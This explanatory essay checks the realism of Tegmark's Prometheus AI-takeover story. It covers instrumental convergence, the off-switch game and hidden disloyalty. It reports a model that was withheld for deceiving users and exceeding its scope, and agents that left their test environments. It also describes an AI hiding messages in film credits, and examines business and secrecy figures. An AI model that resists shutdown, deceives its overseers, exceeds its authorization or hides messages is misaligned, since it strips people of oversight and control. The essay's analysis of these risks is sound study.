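The thought experiment is one case of a broader claim, now known as instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. In his example, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. He held that a very intelligent AI needn't have humane goals, because intelligence and goals can vary independently, but that AIs with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same means.

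Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, took the opposing view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate only because evolution gave humans both. Machines haven't had to compete for survival, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no survival instinct and keeps itself running only to win games.

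In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the claim, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent would have some tendency to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. But confinement leaves few options open, so even Gallow's weaker result gives Prometheus some reason to prefer being outside.

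Other researchers have looked for goals that would make an AI accept control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the owner will stop harmful actions and allow the rest.

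The benefit shrinks when the AI's overseers make mistakes. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The AI assigns probability q to the plan being good, and its overseers judge any plan correctly with probability p.

- If the AI acts at once, the expected value is 20q − 10.
- If it waits for the overseers' decision, the expected value is 10(p + q − 1).

Waiting is better only if the overseers' reliability, p, is higher than the AI's confidence, q. If the overseers are right 90 percent of the time and the AI is 60 percent sure, waiting is worth 5 and acting only 2. If the AI is 99 percent sure, with the same overseers, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting 9.8. The adult in the cell is in the second situation, because the adult is almost certain how to grow food and the children know almost nothing.

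These arguments apply to an AI that pursues lasting goals in the world, so they don't show that Prometheus would try to leave. A system that only answered each question as it came might have no such goals. But the Omegas use Prometheus to plan years ahead and predict how people will react, so it is hard to see it as just a question-answering machine.

### Plans that nobody can check

Prometheus may be able to gain power without escaping its confinement. In its first week it gives the Omegas a step-by-step plan for growing their business, which it then keeps revising. They soon treat it as "the perfect oracle" and ask its advice on everything, including which technologies to develop and whom to bribe. The confinement rules limit what Prometheus can connect to, but they don't make its advice trustworthy.

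The Omegas can check some of Prometheus's work. Engineers can test a battery, and viewers can decide whether they like a film. The hired scientists come to understand the research reports well enough to build what they describe. Advice about which candidate to support or which charity project to fund is much harder to check, because the results take years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The Omegas can also understand a plan without foreseeing all the consequences that Prometheus does.

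Power then moves to the AI gradually. At first the Omegas can compare its suggestions with their own ideas. They still have the authority to say no, but as the suggestions keep working, rejecting one looks more and more like a mistake. The business also grows too complicated for anyone but the AI to run, so stopping becomes expensive. The Omegas could follow only the plans whose reasoning they fully understand, but that would slow them down even more.

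Years of success wouldn't settle whether Prometheus is loyal, because a more capable AI would be better at hiding disloyalty. Suppose the Omegas start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that it is secretly working towards something else, and it then completes 1,000 tasks without a sign of disloyalty. If a disloyal AI would give itself away in one task out of 100, it would have only a 0.004 percent chance of getting through all 1,000 undetected, so the Omegas could be almost certain that Prometheus is loyal. But if it would slip only once in 100,000 tasks, the same record would lower their suspicion only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent.

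Kastner makes the same point in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), a scenario in which a chief executive secretly makes his company's AIs loyal to himself. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that it is harder to find out afterwards what goals an AI has. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension, since people who can't tell what goals an AI has will struggle to give it the right ones. From outside, an AI that serves the chief executive looks the same as one that is using him and will later turn on him. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and Kastner suggests that this risk might deter people from trying.

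The Omegas face a worse version of this problem. Kastner's chief executive at least has his AI trained to be loyal, while the Omegas have decided not to count on Prometheus's loyalty at all. They still let it choose the politicians who will govern much of the world.

### How well companies control their AI now

No company has an AI like Prometheus, but companies already have trouble getting models to stick to their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model was less lazy than before but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users about its work. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always describe its actions accurately.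 It also tended to go beyond the original request without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The Omegas need Prometheus to report honestly, because messages and documents are all they get from it. Encouragingly, OpenAI noticed the problem and held the model back. But Jain also said that the company sets an especially high standard for models it ships to users. The Omegas never release Prometheus, so a standard for releases wouldn't have stopped them from using it.

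OpenAI's safety report on an earlier model in the same family, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The reasons include the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can tell when it is being tested. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that AI agents left their test environments.

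Some of the difficulty comes from how companies train models. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the Hinton Lectures, the Toronto event where Hinton made his comparison, he and Hinton warned that this method rewards a model for high ratings rather than for helping. Field quotes Hinton's point that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended. If the Omegas rewarded Prometheus for advice they approved of, they could end up with an AI that was very good at winning their approval but didn't pursue their goals.

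Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His estimate for the next year alone is about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These are one expert's judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record.

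Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and people can no longer stop them. Under this definition, Prometheus would have taken over if the Omegas had become unable to overrule it, even if it had never escaped from its server room.

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days after the lectures, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. Good's 1965 condition, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it, relied on the same kind of help. Researchers would still have to check the solution before trusting it. A simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line, but nobody yet has a comparable test for what an AI wants.

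## Could the team build a business empire that quickly?

Even if Prometheus obeys the Omegas, they must earn the money for computers, engineers and, later, elections. Tegmark gives enough figures to check how fast they could earn it.

### A weekend on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the Omegas get back two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing and double their money every eight hours. Their money therefore grows 9 percent an hour (1.09^8 is about 2) and eightfold a day. Tegmark says a normal investor might be pleased with 9 percent a year.

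Tegmark doesn't say how much the Omegas start with, but they wouldn't need much. Suppose they spend $5,000 at 8 p.m. on Friday and double their money every eight hours. They have $10,000 by 4 a.m. on Saturday, $40,000 by Saturday evening and $320,000 by 8 p.m. on Sunday. The $320,000 is payment for eight hours of work, so they are now taking in $960,000 a day.

However, the team spends half of this on computing, and in the story it needs $1 million of profit early enough on Sunday to pay for a film that evening. To have $1 million by noon, the team would have to start with about $31,000, which a few well-paid researchers could put up.

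It is less clear whether MTurk had that much work to offer. Amazon published no figures, so researchers had to estimate them. For *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Panos Ipeirotis of New York University recorded the available tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. He found 6.7 million tasks worth $529,259 in total. On a median day, workers completed tasks worth $1,155.

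This method misses some work. If ten people each had to do the same task, Ipeirotis could count it only once, and he missed any task that appeared and disappeared between two hourly checks. He thought his totals were right to within an order of magnitude, so the true figure could have been around $10,000 a day.

The market then grew. Guarino's *How Many Full-Time Mechanical Turks Work for Amazon?* reports Ipeirotis's later estimate that $10 million to $150 million a year passed through MTurk. The Omegas' $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year.

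For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a short paid survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and looked at how often the same people came back. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking animals and seeing how many they catch again. The study found more than 100,000 workers, with about 2,000 active at any given moment.

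*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured pay with a browser plugin that recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The mean was $3.13 an hour and the median about $2, partly because workers spend unpaid time looking for tasks. If 2,000 people earn $3.13 an hour around the clock, the whole market pays about $150,000 a day. This estimate is rough because people who install such a plugin may not be typical, but it falls within Ipeirotis's later range.

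| Estimate of the whole market | Pay per day | The Omegas' $1 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed on a median day, 2009–10 | $1,155 | 870 |
| The same count, if it was ten times too low | $11,550 | 87 |
| Later range, low end | $27,000 | 37 |
| 2,000 workers at $3.13 an hour | $150,000 | 6.7 |
| Later range, high end | $411,000 | 2.4 |

By every estimate, the Omegas earn more than the whole market paid out. Prometheus can also handle only about half of the task categories. If those categories account for half the money, the Omegas would need at least five times as much work as was available.

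The number of tasks is just as unrealistic. The tasks Ipeirotis counted paid 7.9 cents on average, so earning $1 million in a day would take 12.7 million of them, nearly twice as many as he counted in 16 months. The Omegas' timing is also bad, because he found that customers post much less work at weekends.

Customers might post more if the work came back faster and better, but they would have to do so within two days. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* cites an average of 1,278 active customers a day in 2015. Each would have to pay the Omegas about $780 a day.

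The Omegas' fake accounts would also have to earn far more than real ones. Guarino reports that workers on an MTurk forum estimated that no one could earn more than about $20,000 a year, or $55 a day. At that rate, the Omegas would need more than 18,000 accounts to make $1 million a day. With 5,000 accounts, each would have to earn $200 a day.

Opening so many accounts would itself be difficult. *Employer Expectations, Peer Effects and Productivity* (2010) explains that each worker could have only one account, had to give Amazon a bank account number, and faced technical and legal checks. Amazon could also act quickly against accounts it didn't like. *Shepherd's Office. The Politics of Digital Labor* (Zukalova, 2020) describes an art project that asked MTurk workers about their pay and their lives. Amazon suspended the project's account after four hours.

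The two-for-one return itself is believable. It leaves about 4 cents for computing on an average task. If one processor core costs 5 cents an hour, that buys 48 minutes, which is plenty for labelling a picture. So the Omegas could have made good money on MTurk, but much less than the story claims. If they took a tenth of a $150,000-a-day market and spent half of that on computing, they would need more than four months to save $1 million.

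### What language models did to online work

MTurk workers soon started using the Omegas' trick themselves on a small scale. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an experiment in which workers summarised 16 abstracts of medical papers. The researchers estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46 percent of the summaries, based on recorded keystrokes and a program that tries to distinguish human-written from machine-written text.

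A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at around 30 percent when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. But summaries from workers who were asked not to use models contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information, so customers who enforced such a rule could end up with worse work.

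Tegmark was therefore right that customers would unknowingly buy work done by a machine. But the workers and their customers all had access to similar models, so the customers could stop paying for the task and run a model themselves.

Amazon closed MTurk permanently on 30 September 2026. Its notice mentions only a regular assessment of its services, but TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the closure to AI changing the work that people used to do there. Some of that work helped build AI. Amazon advertised the site as a source of labelled training data, and Krista Pawloski, who started working there in 2008, connects the work to AI's development in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*.

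The Omegas' return depends on customers still paying what they would pay a human. Suppose a task pays 8 cents and costs 4 cents to compute. If customers cut the pay to 5 cents after learning that machines can do the task, each dollar spent on computing brings in only $1.25. The money then takes about 25 hours to double instead of eight, and the six doublings from $5,000 to $320,000 take more than six days.

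Larger freelance jobs would give the Omegas more room to earn. The freelance platform Upwork handled about $4 billion of work in 2024, or $11 million a day. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this kind of work AI can do, using 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and video. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

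An AI agent got the same instructions and files as the professional. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1 percent. By either figure, the best score had risen more than sixfold, doubling about every three months.

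If an AI could do 15.8 percent of Upwork's business by value and won all of those jobs, it would take in about $1.7 million a day. That would be enough work for the Omegas to reach their target. But Fable 5 failed on five projects out of six. Unless it could predict which ones it would complete correctly, its accounts would soon get terrible reviews.

The test also leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. But the Omegas don't need Prometheus to do whole jobs, since they can pick the tasks that suit it and leave the rest to people.

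### Games, films and 204 million episodes a day

The Omegas at first expect to earn $10 billion from computer games without coming close to saturating the market, though they later abandon the idea because of the breakout risk. Forty games that each earn $250 million would reach that total. But releasing one such game every day would bring in $91 billion a year, and people worldwide spent only about $110 billion on games in 2017. The team planned a whole suite of new games each day, so it would soon have saturated the market.

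Animation is a more modest business at first. The first film costs just under $1 million in computing, whereas Disney spent about $150 million on *Frozen*. A 100-minute film has 144,000 frames, so the budget allows about $7 a frame. At 5 cents an hour for a processor core, that buys 139 hours of computing per frame, almost five times the roughly 29 hours Pixar needed for *Monsters University* in 2013.

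Time is a bigger problem. The $1 million buys 20 million hours of computing on one core. If the Omegas have twelve hours to render the film on Sunday, they must rent about 1.7 million cores at once. Prometheus would need much more efficient graphics software to finish in time with fewer cores.

The site's income then grows from $10 million a day after one month to $100 million after three, doubling about every 18 days. Tegmark evidently chose these figures with care. In 2016, the year before the book came out, Netflix's revenue was $8.8 billion, or $24 million a day. At a steady rate of growth, the Omegas' site would be earning about $32 million a day after two months, when Tegmark has it overtake Netflix. Disney earned about $152 million a day in its 2016 financial year, so $100 million would indeed begin to rival it.

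Both companies have grown since. Netflix took in about $45 billion in 2025, or $124 million a day. Disney took in about $94 billion in its 2025 financial year, or $259 million a day, much of it from theme parks, cruises and sport. By these figures, the Omegas' revenue after three months would be a little below Netflix's and less than half of Disney's.

To take in $100 million a day at 49 cents an episode, the team would have to sell about 204 million episodes a day. Most episodes last 45 minutes, so viewers would be buying about 153 million hours a day. Netflix said its members watched just over 140 million hours a day in 2017, after ten years of streaming.

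The site would also cost regular viewers more than Netflix. Its price of 49 cents an episode works out at 65 cents an hour, while Netflix earned about 23 cents for each hour its members watched in 2017. Someone who bought two episodes every evening would spend about $30 a month, around three times the price of a Netflix subscription. Tegmark describes the site as cheaper than its competitors, and it would be cheaper than stores that charged about two dollars for a single television episode. Discounts for whole series would help regular viewers, but the site would then have to sell even more episodes to earn the same revenue.

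A hit can spread fast enough. Netflix reported that 142 million households watched the Korean drama *Squid Game* in its first four weeks in 2021. But those households already had Netflix and could start watching at no extra charge. The Omegas have to persuade people to visit a new site and enter their payment details, and on opening day they have only six episodes to sell. A visitor who buys all six spends $2.94, so the Omegas would need 3.4 million such visitors to bring in $10 million.

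Prometheus makes its first film without human guidance, but real AI has so far taken over parts of film production more easily than whole films. In July 2025, Netflix said generative AI had helped create a collapsing building in its Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than conventional visual effects. People still wrote, directed and acted in the series. The Remote Labor Index includes video and animation, but its projects are far smaller than a 45-minute episode. Suppose an episode involves 50 separate jobs and an AI does each acceptably 95 percent of the time. The chance that all 50 are acceptable is about 8 percent, so someone would usually have to find and fix mistakes.

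*El Eternauta* also shows that an established company can use the same tools as a newcomer, which could greatly reduce the Omegas' profits. Suppose a competitor spends $5 million on an episode that 10 million people watch, or 50 cents a viewer. At a price of 49 cents, it loses money, while the Omegas keep nearly all of the 49 cents. If AI cuts the competitor's cost to $50,000, it spends only half a cent a viewer and can charge 5 cents. The Omegas would have to match that price, and the 204 million episodes they sell each day would then earn $10 million instead of $100 million.

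Once everyone can produce shows cheaply, producers compete for viewers' limited time. Companies with famous characters, large advertising budgets and millions of subscribers have an advantage in that competition. A newcomer could still win if its shows were much better. Tegmark assumes the Omegas' shows are, since many fans in his story prefer them to Hollywood's most expensive films.

Being distinctive is harder with tools that everyone has. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that summaries written with language models were good but very similar. Summaries are very different from drama, but a studio that relied on the same model as its competitors might have a similar problem. Only the Omegas have Prometheus, so their media business, like the story's first Friday, depends on the assumption that nobody else is close behind.

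### Inventions that have to work in the real world

By this stage, the Omegas can afford almost any laboratory. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, which the media company takes in every 200 days. Money can't speed up development much, though. Prometheus can propose a new material in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make it, test it and build a factory for it.

| Step | What sets the pace | Typical time |
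|---|---|---|
| Proposing a chip design, material or molecule | Ideas and computing power | Days to years |
| Testing a batch of new proteins | Laboratory work | Weeks |
| Making one batch of advanced chips | Hundreds of processing steps | About 3 months |
| Building a chip factory | Construction and equipment | 2 years or more |
| Bringing a new battery chemistry to market | Testing and scaling up production | About 10 years |
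| Testing a drug in people | Patients' responses | 6–7 years |

Fast thinking directly shortens only the first of these steps. Suppose a research project needs eight rounds of trial and error, each with one month of thinking and five months of building and testing. The project takes 48 months. If an AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes 40 months. If the AI also predicts results so well that two rounds are enough, the total falls to ten months.

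The Omegas' schedule depends mostly on how often Prometheus's ideas are right before anyone has tested them. Tegmark makes the same point when he explains that Prometheus has already figured out the next steps. He assumes it could learn enough from existing data to do this.

Specialised biology models can already design new proteins that bind to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do, but laboratories still have to test which designs work.

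If each of an AI's designs has an independent 10 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 22 of them has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. If only one design in 1,000 worked, the laboratory would have to test about 2,300 for the same chance. The AI would shorten the search, but the laboratory would still have to test the designs because about nine in ten would not bind.

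Binding is also an early step in developing a drug. The protein must then reach the right part of the body, do something useful there and not harm the patient. Companies normally test this in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and takes about a year. Phase II tests different doses and checks for signs that the drug works, often over two years. Phase III compares the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo in a large group, typically over three years.

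The most exciting drugs in Tegmark's story, a weight-loss treatment without side effects and a treatment for common cancers, are only in Phase II trials. For comparison, Novo Nordisk began a Phase II trial of semaglutide, a real weight-loss drug, for obesity in 2015, and US regulators approved it for that use in 2021. The Omegas' two drugs would therefore earn little for years, even if both worked perfectly.

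Better predictions could prevent many failed trials, but they wouldn't make patients respond faster. Doctors have to wait three years to find out whether a cancer drug keeps people alive that long. Detecting rare side effects also takes many patients. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including even one case.

Chips are a better choice for the Omegas because the team needs only enough of them for Prometheus and doesn't have to persuade a regulator or supply a world market. In Tegmark's story, the engineering teams also use their own machines to build better ones, which makes them less dependent on outside suppliers.

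Even so, two years is very little time. If each batch of chips takes three months, the team can fit in at most eight batches one after another. Building a new factory would take the whole two years. The most advanced machines for printing circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, and customers usually order them a year or more ahead. The Omegas would do best to take over existing factories and look for improvements that work with their equipment. Radically new manufacturing methods would probably take longer than Tegmark allows.

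Some of the other inventions run into physical limits. The new battery stores twice the energy of a laptop battery in half the mass, which is four times as much per kilogram. Ordinary lithium-ion cells can't do that, though other chemistries could in theory. The battery also charges in under a minute. If a normal laptop battery holds 60 watt-hours, the new one holds 120, and filling it in a minute takes 7,200 watts. A standard American wall socket supplies about 1,800, so owners would need new wiring to charge it that fast.

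A Finnish company in the story sells a cheap solar panel that is twice as efficient as its best competitors. Good panels in 2017 turned about 22 percent of sunlight into electricity, so this one would reach about 44 percent. A cell made from a single light-absorbing material can't exceed about 33 percent, but laboratories had already passed 44 percent under concentrated sunlight with cells that stack several materials. The story's panel would still require inventing a cheap way to manufacture such cells.

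The room-temperature superconducting wire is harder to judge, because no known material superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. If one exists, finding it could depend mostly on ideas, but making kilometres of wire from it would also require working out how to manufacture it. Physicists discovered the first high-temperature superconductors in 1986, but these are brittle ceramics, and manufacturers took about two decades to turn them into cables for power grids.

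Robots present the largest manufacturing problem. In the story, they gradually replace most workers in industries that employ well over two billion people worldwide, including farming, retail and construction. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take about eleven years to build enough robots to replace a billion workers one for one. Doubling every six months would cut this to about five and a half years. Tegmark says only that the change happens "over the years to come", which leaves enough time for either.

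## Could it all be kept secret?

Every business the Omegas start brings in more people who could expose them. They have to hide that Prometheus exists, that they own all these businesses and that they plan to take over the world.

### Who could find out

| Group | What these people can see | How much they know |
|---|---|---|
| The CEO and the Omegas | Everything | The whole plan |
| Families and friends | A weekend away, supposedly at a company retreat | Nothing |
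| Colleagues and the finance chief | A large private computer cluster, and a team that has stopped asking for money | That the Omegas work on general AI |
| Amazon's staff | Thousands of new task accounts and rapidly growing cloud bills | Nothing |
| Customers for online tasks | Fast, consistent work | Nothing |
| Hired writers and spokespeople | Far more new shows than they can account for | The cover story |
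| Scientists and engineers | Brilliant reports from colleagues they never meet | One piece, their own research |
| Data-centre staff | Busy computers and customers they never deal with | One piece, the site they run |
| Lawyers | Who really owns each company | One large piece, the ownership chain |
| Journalists | The shows, the press office and the supposed studios | Whatever they can dig up |
| Tax and competition authorities | Accounts, payments and mergers | Whatever the companies declare |
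| Intelligence services | Communications, money transfers and satellite images | Possibly most of it |

The cover stories give people an ordinary explanation for what they see. In the Nautilus text, the few employees at the remote "studios" work in marketing and administration. They tell anyone who asks that the production team is somewhere else and isn't giving interviews. There are so many subcontractors that most employees can assume somebody else is doing the bulk of the work.

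The scientists would be harder to fool. People who read a brilliant report usually want to talk to its author, but the author of these reports is Prometheus, an AI. Sooner or later someone would phone, look the author up or suggest meeting at a conference, and the Omegas would need a convincing excuse every time.

The lawyers are the greatest threat to secrecy outside the team because they hold documents showing the chain of ownership. The Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca set up shell companies for almost 40 years before an anonymous source gave journalists 11.5 million of its files. The resulting reports, the Panama Papers of 2016, drew on records of more than 200,000 companies.

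Outsiders could also notice clues without an insider's help. The Omegas flood the world's patent offices with inventions through proxies. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, and American law requires each one to name a human inventor, so the Omegas would need many people willing to take credit for work they hadn't done. Investment firms in the story find that their trading algorithms have stopped working, as if someone were always outsmarting them. Political commentators notice that the new channels all push in the same direction. Tegmark's plot requires that nobody puts these clues together.

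Prometheus might even contact outsiders itself. In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark imagines a viewer who notices that the first letters of the lines in a film's credits spell out a message. It leads him to two hundred words of instructions hidden in the dialogue, including a request not to tell anyone. The Omegas release far too many films to check each one for hidden messages.

### A formula for leaks

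The usual objection to a plot this big is that somebody would talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to work out how soon. He assumes that everyone involved has the same small chance of giving the secret away each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance p of exposing it, then

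φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here φ (phi) is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year, which Grimes uses as the yearly rate of exposure. L is the chance that the secret is out after t years.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's forensic laboratory was using unreliable methods. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

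| Case | People who could have known, at most | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With the lowest and highest of these rates, the Omegas' chances of exposure over five years would be:

| Insiders | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
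| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

If only the Omega Team knew the secret, fifty people might have to keep it. A thousand would be enough to include the lawyers and the shell-company managers who know where their orders come from. If the engineers, data-centre managers and party officials all had to know, the number would be something like 10,000.

The number of people who know the secret would probably grow over time. Suppose 50 people know in the first year, 1,000 in years two and three, and 10,000 in years four and five. The chance of exposure over the five years is about 8 percent at the low rate and 90 percent at the high rate. To keep it below 5 percent, the Omegas could share the secret with about 2,500 people at the low rate, but only 42 at the high rate.

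### How far to trust the formula

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen thinks we can learn very little from these numbers. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he points out that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that never did, so the true leak rate could be much lower.

The headcounts could be too high, which would make the true leak rate higher. The PRISM case counts the entire NSA staff of 30,000, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, says the real number of participants could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a leak rate 100 times as high. Fifty insiders would then have a 10 percent chance of exposure over five years instead of 0.1 percent. These two problems shift the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

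Robbins also found a calculus mistake that affects results for plots whose membership changes. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes it, and the example above with growing numbers uses the corrected version. The table assumes a constant number of insiders, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

Another oddity of the formula is that even a plot with a billion members takes three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, because φ can't exceed 1. A more consistent version would change the figures in the table by only a few percentage points.

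Hagen, drawing on work by the philosopher M Dentith, points out that the people who exposed the three scandals weren't conspirators. Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct in his laboratory that he had taken no part in. Keeping the core team small therefore doesn't remove the Omegas' risk of exposure. A data centre technician or a colleague outside the team could work out enough to raise the alarm, and the Omegas employ many more people like that than they have insiders.

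On the other hand, a leak doesn't always expose a secret. Hagen cites people who claimed to have taken part in famous assassinations but changed few minds. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals. Hagen adds that many plots need secrecy only until they succeed.

Grimes also treats the leak rate as constant. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the model, he calls the process memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak doesn't depend on how long the secret has already been kept. Real insiders might become more careless over the years, or more worried about what they are doing. An Omega who joined to help humanity might feel differently once the team starts paying bribes and organising coups.

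### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which Tegmark uses to explain the team's motives, is also a good test of how well a huge organisation can hide its purpose. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) gives its peak workforce as 125,310. He estimates that, because of high turnover, it had employed about half a million people by August 1945, or one American in 250. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for a couple of thousand workers at most.

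The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* explains that only officials and leading scientists knew the project's real purpose. One man who asked at his job interview what he would be working on learned only that it was secret. The Omegas similarly hide the purpose of the work from their engineers and data-centre staff.

People still talked. The project's official history records more than 1,500 investigations into leaks or loose talk since September 1943, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). If the project had 100,000 workers on average over two years, that is 7.5 cases per 1,000 people per year, or about 30 times Grimes's highest rate. Most cases seem to have been accidents, and the leaks didn't reveal the project to the public. Several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by mentioning uranium-235 in their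 sermons, but the source turned out to be a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

A reporter could learn a lot from local rumours. In March 1944, the Cleveland Press ran a story about a mysterious town of scientists near Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station, that the reporter had pieced the story together from rumours in nearby Santa Fe. People living near an Omega chip laboratory could start similar rumours.

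The spies did far more damage. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets about Britain's decision to begin bomb research within days of it, in 1941. Later, several people inside the Manhattan Project passed on technical details, as described in Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014):

- Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave his courier detailed information about the bomb.
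- Theodore Hall, who joined Los Alamos straight from Harvard at 18, handed over a report on its scientists and the basic principle of the implosion bomb.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied a rough sketch and twelve pages of notes.
- George Koval, a trained Soviet agent, reported on the factories at Oak Ridge and on a device for starting the bomb's chain reaction.

The Manhattan Project's security officers didn't realise how badly they had failed. The project's internal history claimed in 1944 that they had stopped any substantial information from getting out, according to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). One agent had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. The FBI did not identify another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's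 *The fourth atomic spy*.

Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were the four known spies among roughly 2,000 people at Los Alamos. Over two years, that is one spy per 1,000 people per year. At that rate, a team of 50 would have a 22 percent chance of having at least one spy within five years. The Omegas' CEO chose the team personally, which might lower the risk, but Los Alamos also screened its staff. Hall later said he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons would be dangerous. An idealistic Omega could easily think the same about a monopoly on Prometheus.

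A spy could do even more harm to the Omegas. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets learned from spies which methods worked and could avoid the Americans' dead ends. They still had to build an industry to make the bomb. Wellerstein mentions estimates that their project employed about 600,000 people, and they tested their first bomb four years after the Americans. Someone who stole Prometheus's code would need only enough computers to run it, and could then ask Prometheus for help with the next steps.

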